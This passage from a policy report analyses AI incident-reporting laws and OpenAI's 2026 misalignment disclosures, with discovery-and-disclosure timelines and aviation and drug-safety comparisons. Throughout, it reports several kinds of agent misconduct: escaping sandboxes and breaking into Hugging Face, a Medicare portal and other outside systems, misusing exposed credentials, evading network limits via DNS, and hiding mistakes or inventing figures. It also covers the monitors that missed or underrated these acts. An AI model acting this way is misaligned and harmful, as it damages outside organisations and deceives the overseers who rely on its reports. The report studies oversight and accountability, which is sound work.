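New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, and it may also start earlier. Under California's wording, a developer can argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until it finishes investigating. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that a company in New York must tell the state within 72 hours if it reasonably believes an incident has occurred. But Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), the source of the penalties in the table, reports that the 72 hours start when the company determines that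 an incident occurred, which would leave about as much room for delay as in California.

Both accounts date from December 2025, before Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the final version keeps the 72-hour limit. The reports go to the new office instead of the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The attorney general still enforces the law, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that private citizens cannot sue under it.

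The public will see little of what developers report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 1 January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that combines and anonymises the information. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI booking agent couldn't learn from that summary whether the agent's underlying model had caused an accident elsewhere.

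### Systems, models and stolen weights

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to one of the four kinds of harm listed earlier. A system is something people can use, such as the booking agent, while a model is one component of it. The definition fits Article 73, since the provider of a system knows its purpose and can often name its customers. It fits Article 55 badly, because a model's developer may supply the model for thousands of systems built by other companies and never hear that one of them hurt somebody.

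The code of practice partly closes this gap. Developers that sign it agree to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and to make it easy for other companies and users to report problems to them. They must report a harm even when they have only a reasonable suspicion that their model led to it.

If criminals copy a model's weights, the developer permanently loses control of that copy, even though no system has malfunctioned and nobody has been hurt yet. The code treats this theft as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days. A company that has not signed the code, such as Meta, which declined to in 2025, could argue that Article 55 does not require such a report.

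California's SB 53 makes the theft of a model's weights reportable in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. The law's whistleblower section defines "critical safety incident" more broadly than its reporting section does, and includes thefts that result in property damage. A theft that led to $10 million of property damage but no deaths or injuries would therefore be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower section, but the developer probably wouldn't have to report it.

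### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 covers models that a company has not released. A developer must report incidents involving any of its frontier models and state whether each incident was associated with internal use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and send the summaries to the state every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. New York requires the same statement about internal use in an incident report.

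European law is less clear about models used only inside the company that developed them. Article 73 applies only to systems that a provider has placed on the market. For general-purpose models, the introductory text of the AI Act exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also says that models in the top risk class should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Courts can use this text to interpret the Act, but it creates no duties by itself, so a developer could still argue that a model it has never offered to anyone falls outside Article 55.

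OpenAI's governance framework covers internally used models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that they get around human oversight. This matters because several of the cases OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 involved models it had not released.

### Near misses

None of the four regimes requires companies to report near misses in general. California comes closest with its fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer. The 24-hour rule speeds up the report of a critical safety incident that threatens lives, but it applies only to events that already fit one of the four kinds of incident.

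The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It covered events such as a model acting without a user's request, or a serious failure of its safeguards, when they gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. The final law uses California's term, "critical safety incident", and aligns some key definitions with California's, so it probably also leaves out most near misses.

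In Europe, the code requires developers to report one kind of near miss, the theft of a model's weights, even if no one has misused the stolen copy. Otherwise, developers supply data on near misses only as background to a report on a serious incident. If an agent tried 40 times to delete a hospital's patient records and a backup system stopped it each time, the provider would have no serious incident to report until an attempt succeeded and harmed someone.

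### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, sets out a voluntary scheme for reporting events that fall below these legal thresholds. It defines misalignment as behaviour that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. The definition doesn't require anyone to have been harmed.

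Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether the case affected anyone outside the company. They also decide whether to disclose it. Published reports describe the event, how the company found it, any harm and what the company will do next, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI may publish a report before it has fixed the problem.

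How quickly OpenAI publishes depends on the complexity of the case. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives a target of six business days for cases that are ready for disclosure and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify a third party, go to a slower track with no fixed timetable. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this incident would have gone to the slow track.

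As a result, OpenAI has promised the fastest publication for the simplest cases and no date for those most likely to have hurt outsiders. Some of these reports should be delayed, because publishing details of a break-in before the victim has repaired its defences could invite another attack. But that doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim. Security researchers often warn the affected company privately at once and set a date for publication, commonly 90 days later. OpenAI could adopt a similar limit for the slow track.

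OpenAI released six reports along with the framework:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own notes telling itself to ignore its normal constraints.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, altered summaries of its work to hide mistakes from users.
- A model looking for a county's earnings figures used somebody's exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures when it still couldn't find them.
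- A model that a user had asked about lakes found the answer with a program, then uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as its source.
- Several models used a software repository as a message board.
- A group of agents shared files through a public website, although their task allowed only local files.

Few of these cases would probably have been reportable under any of the laws in the table, because none is known to have injured anyone or caused serious damage. The unreleased model's notes come closest to California's category of deceiving the developer, but OpenAI would have to report them only if the model had been trying to subvert its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries misled users, not the developer. A voluntary scheme therefore brings to light cases that companies would probably not have to report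 by law.

These cases also show a weakness in both the scheme and the legal duties, which is that every deadline starts when a company learns of an event, or later. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* says that OpenAI discovered the lake case on 25 May 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes what appears to be the same case and dates it to October 2025. If it is the same case and both dates are correct, about seven months passed before even a 72-hour deadline would have started. Short deadlines therefore achieve little unless the law also requires companies to look for such events.

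OpenAI still decides what to publish. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the scheme a step in the right direction but pointed out it "remains internal and voluntary", according to NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026). OpenAI warned that its six reports do not show how often its models misbehave. An outsider can't calculate a rate from cases a company selects, especially without knowing how many tasks it checked.

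How a company classifies an event can also affect when it discloses it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI treated the wiki episode as a research finding and the Hugging Face episode as a security incident. OpenAI disclosed the wiki episode only after the researchers had published.

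OpenAI said in its defence that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which does set deadlines. Both are partly right. The code covers serious incidents, and much of the misbehaviour in the six reports is far less serious. But the code already sets deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including in cases that OpenAI's own scheme would send to the slow track. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

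### Public incident databases

Outsiders mostly rely on databases built from the news to learn about AI accidents. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020 and is modeled on aviation's accident records. Anyone can submit an article or report, and editors group submissions about the same event. By 2026 it contained more than 1,300 incidents. It accepts alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment, so its definition of an incident is much broader than those in the reporting laws.

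The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news worldwide and groups articles about the same event. The software separates incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which AI plausibly could have. Automation lets the monitor cover far more events than volunteer editors could, but the software makes mistakes about which articles describe the same event and what role AI played.

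Both depend on journalists. A chatbot's role in a teenager's death attracts coverage, but a system that wrongly rejects 500 loan applications may not, because none of the applicants can see the pattern. The press can miss even a conspicuous case such as RubyGems, where a database built from the May coverage could have recorded at most a suspicion that AI was involved.

News reports also contain little information about technical causes. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database. They accepted the criticism that the database is a poor source of lessons about how systems fail because it relies on the media. They found it more useful for studying what happens after an incident, such as how developers, victims and lawmakers respond.

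The number of incidents in a database cannot show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. If the number doubles in a year, AI may be failing more often, but more people may also be using it or more journalists may be writing about it. Calculating an accident rate would require figures on use, which only AI companies have.

### How much goes unreported?

To measure under-reporting, researchers need a second count of the same events. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the drug reactions reported to official systems with those researchers found in other ways, such as by searching patients' records. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not reached the official system.

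That figure can't be applied directly to AI. Much drug reporting depends on busy doctors, while the new AI laws apply to a few large companies with automated logs. But a doctor can see that the patient took the drug, whereas someone harmed by an AI system may not know it was involved.

Medical devices that use AI are a closer comparison. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports of malfunctions and injuries in the US Food and Drug Administration's database for about 950 devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports. The others may be safe, but a device with no faults looks the same in the database as one whose faults nobody noticed. The paper concluded that the existing system was inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices, even though manufacturers must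 by law report to it.

Where two incomplete lists exist, statisticians can estimate how many events are missing from both. If one list has *a* events, the other has *b*, and *m* events appear on both, the estimated total is

N = (a × b) / m

Suppose journalists have recorded 200 AI incidents and insurers 150, with 30 on both lists. The journalists found 30 of the insurers' 150, or a fifth. If they also found a fifth of all incidents, the total is about 1,000. The two lists together contain 320 different incidents, so about 680 are missing from both.

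The method assumes that an event's presence on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. In practice, dramatic events tend to appear on both, which makes *m* too large and the estimate too low. The same problem affects the comparison of OpenAI's automated reviewer with staff reports. The reviewer caught everything that staff had reported, so the formula implies that it misses nothing. But staff probably report the most obvious cases, which are also the easiest for software to catch.

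Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, since a report can lead to a fine, bad publicity or a lawsuit. Aviation reduced this problem by protecting people who report. In the United States, pilots can report errors and near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, and those who do so within ten days usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year. California keeps developers' reports confidential, but SB 53 doesn't give them similar protection from penalties.

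California's first yearly summary will provide an official total to compare with the public databases. But the state will anonymise and combine the reports, so researchers probably won't be able to tell which incidents appear on both lists. Without knowing the overlap, they can't use the formula, so they won't be able to work out from the summary alone how many incidents are missing.

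## How long did it take to discover and disclose the incidents of 2026?

Several AI incidents from 2026 became public with enough dates to measure how long discovery and disclosure took, though nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. Four dates matter for each: when the incident began, when the developer found out, when the developer told the victim, and when the public learned of it.

The table lists cases in which AI agents got into or misused outside systems without permission. "Unknown" means the developers' statements and the press reports named below give no date.

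| Incident | Start | Developer finds out | Developer tells the victim | Public learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | 11 May | Unknown | By 11 September | The attack in May; OpenAI's role on 11 September |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown, but before it became public | Unknown | By 11 September |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia (OpenAI) | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September |
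| Parks service, New South Wales (OpenAI) | June | 29 September | 1 October | 2 October |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | The break-in on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Three organisations breached during evaluations (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Fourth breach during testing (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 9 September |
| Breaches during Gemini tests (Google) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

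OpenAI confirmed its part in the RubyGems attack 123 days after the attack began, once outside researchers had linked the company to it. It was also slow to disclose the German wiki case. The Standard reports that OpenAI kept that case secret while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers the first Anthropic row, in which three models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April. One of them, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. At least 13 weeks passed between the earliest of these evaluations and Anthropic's announcement, but without a discovery date, we can't tell how long Anthropic was unaware of the problem. The Google row has no dates, so it can't be used to estimate delay.

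### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent looking for a statistic broke into a website run by Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Researchers could use the website to look up totals, such as how much Medicare spent on a type of treatment.

IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account. The company was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them.

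The Australian magazine Information Age has published a timeline based on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It turned to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. It found that the server would run commands sent through the public search page, without a password. It then read internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records.

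Services Australia did not notice the breach, and OpenAI found it while reviewing its agents' past activity. Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* dates the discovery to 11 August, while the Australian documents show only that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The time difference could account for the extra day. Nearly a month later, on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address Services Australia had set up for security tip-offs from the public.

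Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the break-in to the email. OpenAI took 54 of those days to discover the breach and the other 30 to report it. (The count pairs the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the gap was just under 83 days.)

A reporting deadline could have shortened only the 30 days between discovery and disclosure to the victim. If OpenAI had been required to tell the victim within 72 hours of discovery, the limit New York sets for reports to the state, Services Australia would have heard by 14 August, 57 days after the break-in instead of 84. That is a big improvement, but most of the delay would have remained.

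OpenAI attributed the 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The investigation had not settled the facts, which weakens this explanation. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords and keys, but OpenAI's public statement later that month said the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. The owner of a system needs to know about stolen credentials early, because they usually work until someone changes them.

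Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information", Information Age reports.

The Australian government then added further delays. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and no one noticed it until 2.12 pm on Friday, almost 36 hours later. The agency's security team began to test the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, 15 September. It told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, at 5.26 pm that day and took the portal offline at 6 pm.

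The portal therefore went offline about 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI was responsible for all but the last five and a half days of that delay. Until the agency acted, anyone else who found the same flaw might have used it. The government needed some of its time to check the report, since the minister responsible said the inbox attracts hoaxes. But the agency has a security centre that operates 24 hours a day, so a phone call to the right person could have saved at least the first day and a half.

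News of the breach also spread slowly within the government. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email. Services Australia had rated the incident "low impact", which partly explains the delay.

The public found out on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at a press conference in New York. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also promised to examine why government systems had failed to detect it. This was two weeks after the email and 97 days after the break-in. OpenAI had published six other cases of misbehaviour on 16 September but left this one out. The government was in no hurry to disclose the breach either. The released messages show that the security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish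 anything about it without mutual agreement.

### Hugging Face

OpenAI identified its agents as the source of the Hugging Face attack nine days after they first broke in, and told Hugging Face the same day. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents escaped their restricted environment and reached the internet during a test of their hacking ability. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. On 11 July they began running their own commands on its servers, and they kept extending their access until 13 July.

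Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alarm went off inside OpenAI's network. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

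The Hugging Face intrusion came to light faster than the Medicare case mainly because the victim noticed it. In its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the agents and begun reconstructing the attack by the time the two companies made contact. The intrusion was also much larger. Agents ran code on 41 server processes, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private collections of code. The Medicare agent was looking for one statistic and left a small test file behind.

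Hugging Face's announcement also gave OpenAI evidence to compare with its own. Each company had part of the evidence, and the matching credentials linked the two parts. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server's name in its records, along with an outside storage account that the agents had used. OpenAI had nothing comparable for the Medicare breach, because Services Australia didn't know about it.

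Luck also played a part in the discovery. The alarm of 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says that activity contributed nothing to the Hugging Face break-in. If those agents had not attacked the internal network, OpenAI might have taken longer to investigate, though Hugging Face might still have made the connection from the server name.

Nine days is also generous to OpenAI, because the company had seen earlier signs of trouble. Its agents could download approved software through an internal server called Artifactory. In May they began leaving notes for each other there, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the network. Staff traced it to a hacking test but decided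 they did not need to stop the test.

On 5 July, after the server crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The staff took the server offline and fixed several weaknesses. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later, agents were back on the internet.

Counting from 26 May, OpenAI took 55 days to connect its agents' behaviour with a break-in, almost exactly as long as it took to discover the Medicare breach. Staff apparently had no warnings in the Medicare case, but they did receive warnings in the 55 days after 26 May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on signs as well as to see them, which better detection alone would not have fixed.

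The public has to rely on OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### OpenAI's search of its old records

The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to look for other victims. In an update on 28 July, it reported a "small number" of cases in which models had used exposed credentials to get into accounts on other services. By the hearing on 6 October, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The July count was therefore a poor guide to the later total, which may still be rising.

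The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI's review covers tests going back to November 2025. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data with the help of its own models. It has set aside around 7,000 specialised chips for the job and spends more than $500,000 a day on it.

Many of the cases are minor compared with the Hugging Face case. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* gives examples of agents that used exposed passwords, opened parts of websites meant for internal use, or got around paywalls. Website owners could easily miss this kind of access because it may look like an ordinary visit.

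At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to search, so Services Australia's warning depended partly on Hugging Face having caught a different group of agents.

Early official descriptions of the other Australian cases also understated what had happened. On the day of the announcement, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agents' dealings with three other government websites appeared to have been "entirely normal" and to have involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later said that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health agency's reporting system, and had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Institute of Health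 and Welfare. Australia's public broadcaster then reported that hundreds of agents had spent almost a week trying to access the institute's data.

Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched for unauthorised contact between its models and Australian government systems and found none. This is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough. OpenAI's first searches would have missed the Medicare breach, which it found about three weeks after it began responding to the Hugging Face attack.

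### The 48-hour notice

In early October OpenAI disclosed another Australian case. An agent had queried a fire-history service run by the New South Wales parks agency and collected summary statistics that are not normally public. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026) credits new measures, including real-time monitoring, with getting a notice to the state within 48 hours.

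The 48 hours began when OpenAI found the breach. Cybernews reports that the company became aware of it on 29 September and spent 48 hours reviewing it before notifying the Australian authorities on 1 October. OpenAI and the state government both believe that the breach took place in June. If they are right, the notice came at least 93 days after the breach, a longer total delay than in the Medicare case.

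OpenAI told ABC News that it found the breach during its wider investigation, a search of old records, so real-time monitoring did not find this one either (*OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026). The time from discovery to notice fell from 30 days to two, and OpenAI also informed the national cyber agency directly. These changes are worthwhile, but OpenAI made them in one case, a few days after the prime minister had publicly criticised it.

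In October OpenAI said it had tested its new monitoring system on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system could have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare agent. Both claims are plausible, but detecting an attack that the company has studied for months should be easier than detecting new kinds of misbehaviour.

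A real case on 20 September is better evidence. An agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It got around its network restrictions through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up internet addresses, and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this after about 15 minutes, and an employee began to review it three minutes later, much faster than 54 days.

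But OpenAI stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later, Mediafax reports. It then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in the same way, and the monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of them. Some alerts were also easy to misread. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, reviewers sometimes concluded that it had not got out, although it had sent requests to the outside world.

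A response within two and a half hours, like the one in September, may be quick enough for some attacks. At Hugging Face, agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code in one place to controlling machines across several clusters, so a response that fast would have interrupted them about a fifth of the way through. But this assumes that the first alert is correct and that someone takes it seriously, which was not the case at OpenAI in June.

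### Which incidents get into the table

Only the Medicare, parks service and Hugging Face cases have all four dates, even approximately, and all three involve OpenAI, so an average delay calculated from them would mean very little. The table also can't show which company has the most dangerous agents. OpenAI has more rows than its rivals partly because it has searched its records on a very large scale and told the people affected.

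The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, which makes the delays look shorter than they are. Suppose ten breaches occur in June, and developers find five of them after 60 days and the other five after a year. A table drawn up in December would list only the first five, with an average delay of 60 days, while the average for all ten would be more than 200 days.

The harm in these cases was limited, as far as anyone knows. No one was injured, and the Medicare agent obtained spending totals and technical files. People would notice a more serious harm much sooner. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers, staff would know within minutes, but they might not know that an agent was responsible, or whose it was. RubyGems noticed the flood of packages while it was happening but waited four months for OpenAI to confirm its role. The time it took to trace these incidents to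 a developer may therefore be a better guide to what would happen in a disaster than the time it took to discover them.

Most of the agents were also in training or testing at the time. Customers usually tell a company when its product goes wrong, but people affected by an internal test may not know the test exists. OpenAI's technical report says the safeguards on its released products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but the company had switched many of them off to measure what its models could do. A law that required monitoring only after release would not have covered these tests.

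## Do early harms lead to action before larger ones?

The incidents of 2026 did little lasting damage, as far as anyone knows. Outcome-based rules depend on warnings like these, because such rules can prevent a catastrophe only if smaller harms come first and somebody acts on them in time. Aviation and medicine have had many chances to act on early harm, with mixed results.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

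On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board, according to a hearing memo of the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). Another MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019. The crash killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the MAX on 13 March, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022). That was three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first.

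Both aircraft crashed after one faulty sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A government inspector general found that FAA engineers did not fully understand the software until after the Lion Air crash, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on what to do if the nose kept dropping, but the order didn't mention MCAS. In December it estimated that if Boeing never fixed the software, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing about 2,900 people, even if 99 crews out of 100 reacted correctly. The FAA still left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on a fix.

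One reason may be that the danger looked small in the short term. Fifteen crashes over about 45 years averages one every three years, or roughly a 10% chance in any four months. The chance would have been lower at first, because Boeing had delivered only a small part of the planned fleet. The next crash came about three months after the estimate.

In the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the majority staff blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee titled its section on the risk estimate "Gambling with the Public's Safety". A later Department of Transportation review was milder about the three days after the Ethiopian crash. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the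 FAA had been waiting for more detailed data and had not overruled its own staff, although its guidance on assessing risk after an accident was a decade old.

The Lion Air aircraft had also had a near miss the evening before it crashed, when a different crew flew it with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew regained control by switching off the motor that moved the tail surface. Indonesia's accident investigators found in their final report of October 2019 that the pilots' written notes had left out some of the most important symptoms. Engineers therefore missed the fault and cleared the aircraft to fly again the next morning.

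The FAA acted much faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight without killing anyone. The next day it grounded similar aircraft for 20 days. The fault was easier to see and inspect than a software error, but the FAA had also spent the previous five years answering for its slow response to MCAS.

### Vioxx

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. Merck, its manufacturer, hoped it would cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. By March 2000 Merck had the results of a trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, half of whom took Vioxx and half an older painkiller, naproxen. Claire Bombardier, Loren Laine and colleagues published the results that November in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis* (2000). Vioxx roughly halved serious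 stomach problems, but 0.4% of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. In 2005 the journal's editors added that the paper had omitted three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, which brought the total to 20, compared with 4 in the naproxen group.

Merck argued that Vioxx only looked dangerous in the trial because naproxen, the drug it was compared with, protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Merck was right. The FDA's advisers discussed the results in February 2001, but the agency had no power to dictate the wording of a label, and the new heart information wasn't added to the Vioxx label until April 2002.

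Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial. Robert Bresalier, Robert Sandler and colleagues reported the results in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (2005). Among 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo.

By then millions of Americans had taken Vioxx. *Risk of Acute Myocardial Infarction and Sudden Cardiac Death* (David Graham, David Campen and colleagues, 2005) estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The paper extrapolated from the increase in risk seen in trials and the number of prescriptions, rather than counting patients. Vioxx was on the market for 64 months, and Merck had the naproxen results for the last 54 of them. If the harm was spread evenly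 over the 64 months, more than 70,000 cases came after the first clear signal, even on the lower estimate.

In *Risk of Cardiovascular Events and Rofecoxib*, Peter Jüni, Linda Nartey and colleagues (2004) added each trial of Vioxx (rofecoxib) to a pooled analysis in the order the trials became available. By the end of 2000, the pooled results already showed that the drug more than doubled the risk of a heart attack. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn it several years earlier. It is easier to pool the right trials in hindsight, but both Merck and the FDA had a specific reason to look for this risk from the spring of 2000.

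### What makes early warnings work

A vaccine from the same period had a much better outcome. The FDA licensed RotaShield, which protected babies against a common cause of severe diarrhoea, in August 1998. By July 1999 doctors and parents had sent a national reporting system 15 reports of vaccinated babies with a dangerous folding of the bowel. That month, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that doctors temporarily stop giving the vaccine (*Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, 1999). The manufacturer withdrew it in October.

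Fifteen reports were enough because the condition is rare in babies and most cases came within days of a dose. Officials also knew roughly how many doses doctors had given (1.5 million) and how many cases to expect without the vaccine. Heart attacks are common in older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect a painkiller. AI harms also vary in how easy they are to notice. A few extra medication mistakes among a chatbot's users are much harder to spot than two thousand strange packages on RubyGems.

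Having frequent comparable events also helps. Suppose an aircraft type has made 250,000 flights and crashed once. The 95% confidence interval for its true crash rate is 0.1 to 22 per million flights, so it might be as safe as other modern jets or about a hundred times more dangerous. Investigators can narrow this range only by finding the cause of the crash or by studying smaller, more frequent faults.

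AI has had many such events. Several of the OpenAI agents in the 2026 incidents got around restrictions to get information for a task. But a developer may replace a model within months, whereas an airliner keeps the same basic design for decades, so evidence about one model is only a partial guide to its successor.

Only AI developers have the usage figures needed to calculate how often accidents happen. OpenAI searched old records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. The company could therefore work out how often its agents break into things and whether the rate is rising.

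Investigators learn about near misses only if people report them, as the Lion Air crew's incomplete notes show. AI companies have no general duty to report near misses, and they lack the protection that American pilots get for reporting their own mistakes.

Finally, someone must have the power to withdraw the product. The FAA could ground the MAX by emergency order, and the European Commission can now restrict access to AI models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, was still asking Congress in November for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Authority to halt deployment would not have stopped the agents at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them. A developer also cannot recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights.

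Regulators with good information and the power to act may still delay. The FAA had flight counts, a reporting system for near misses, a known cause and the power to ground the aircraft, but it let the Boeing 737 MAX fly for 135 days after the first crash.

### What followed the Hugging Face break-in

The reactions to the Hugging Face break-in were quick by comparison. The table shows the number of days since 11 July, when OpenAI's agents first got in.

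| Reaction | Date | Days after the break-in began | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
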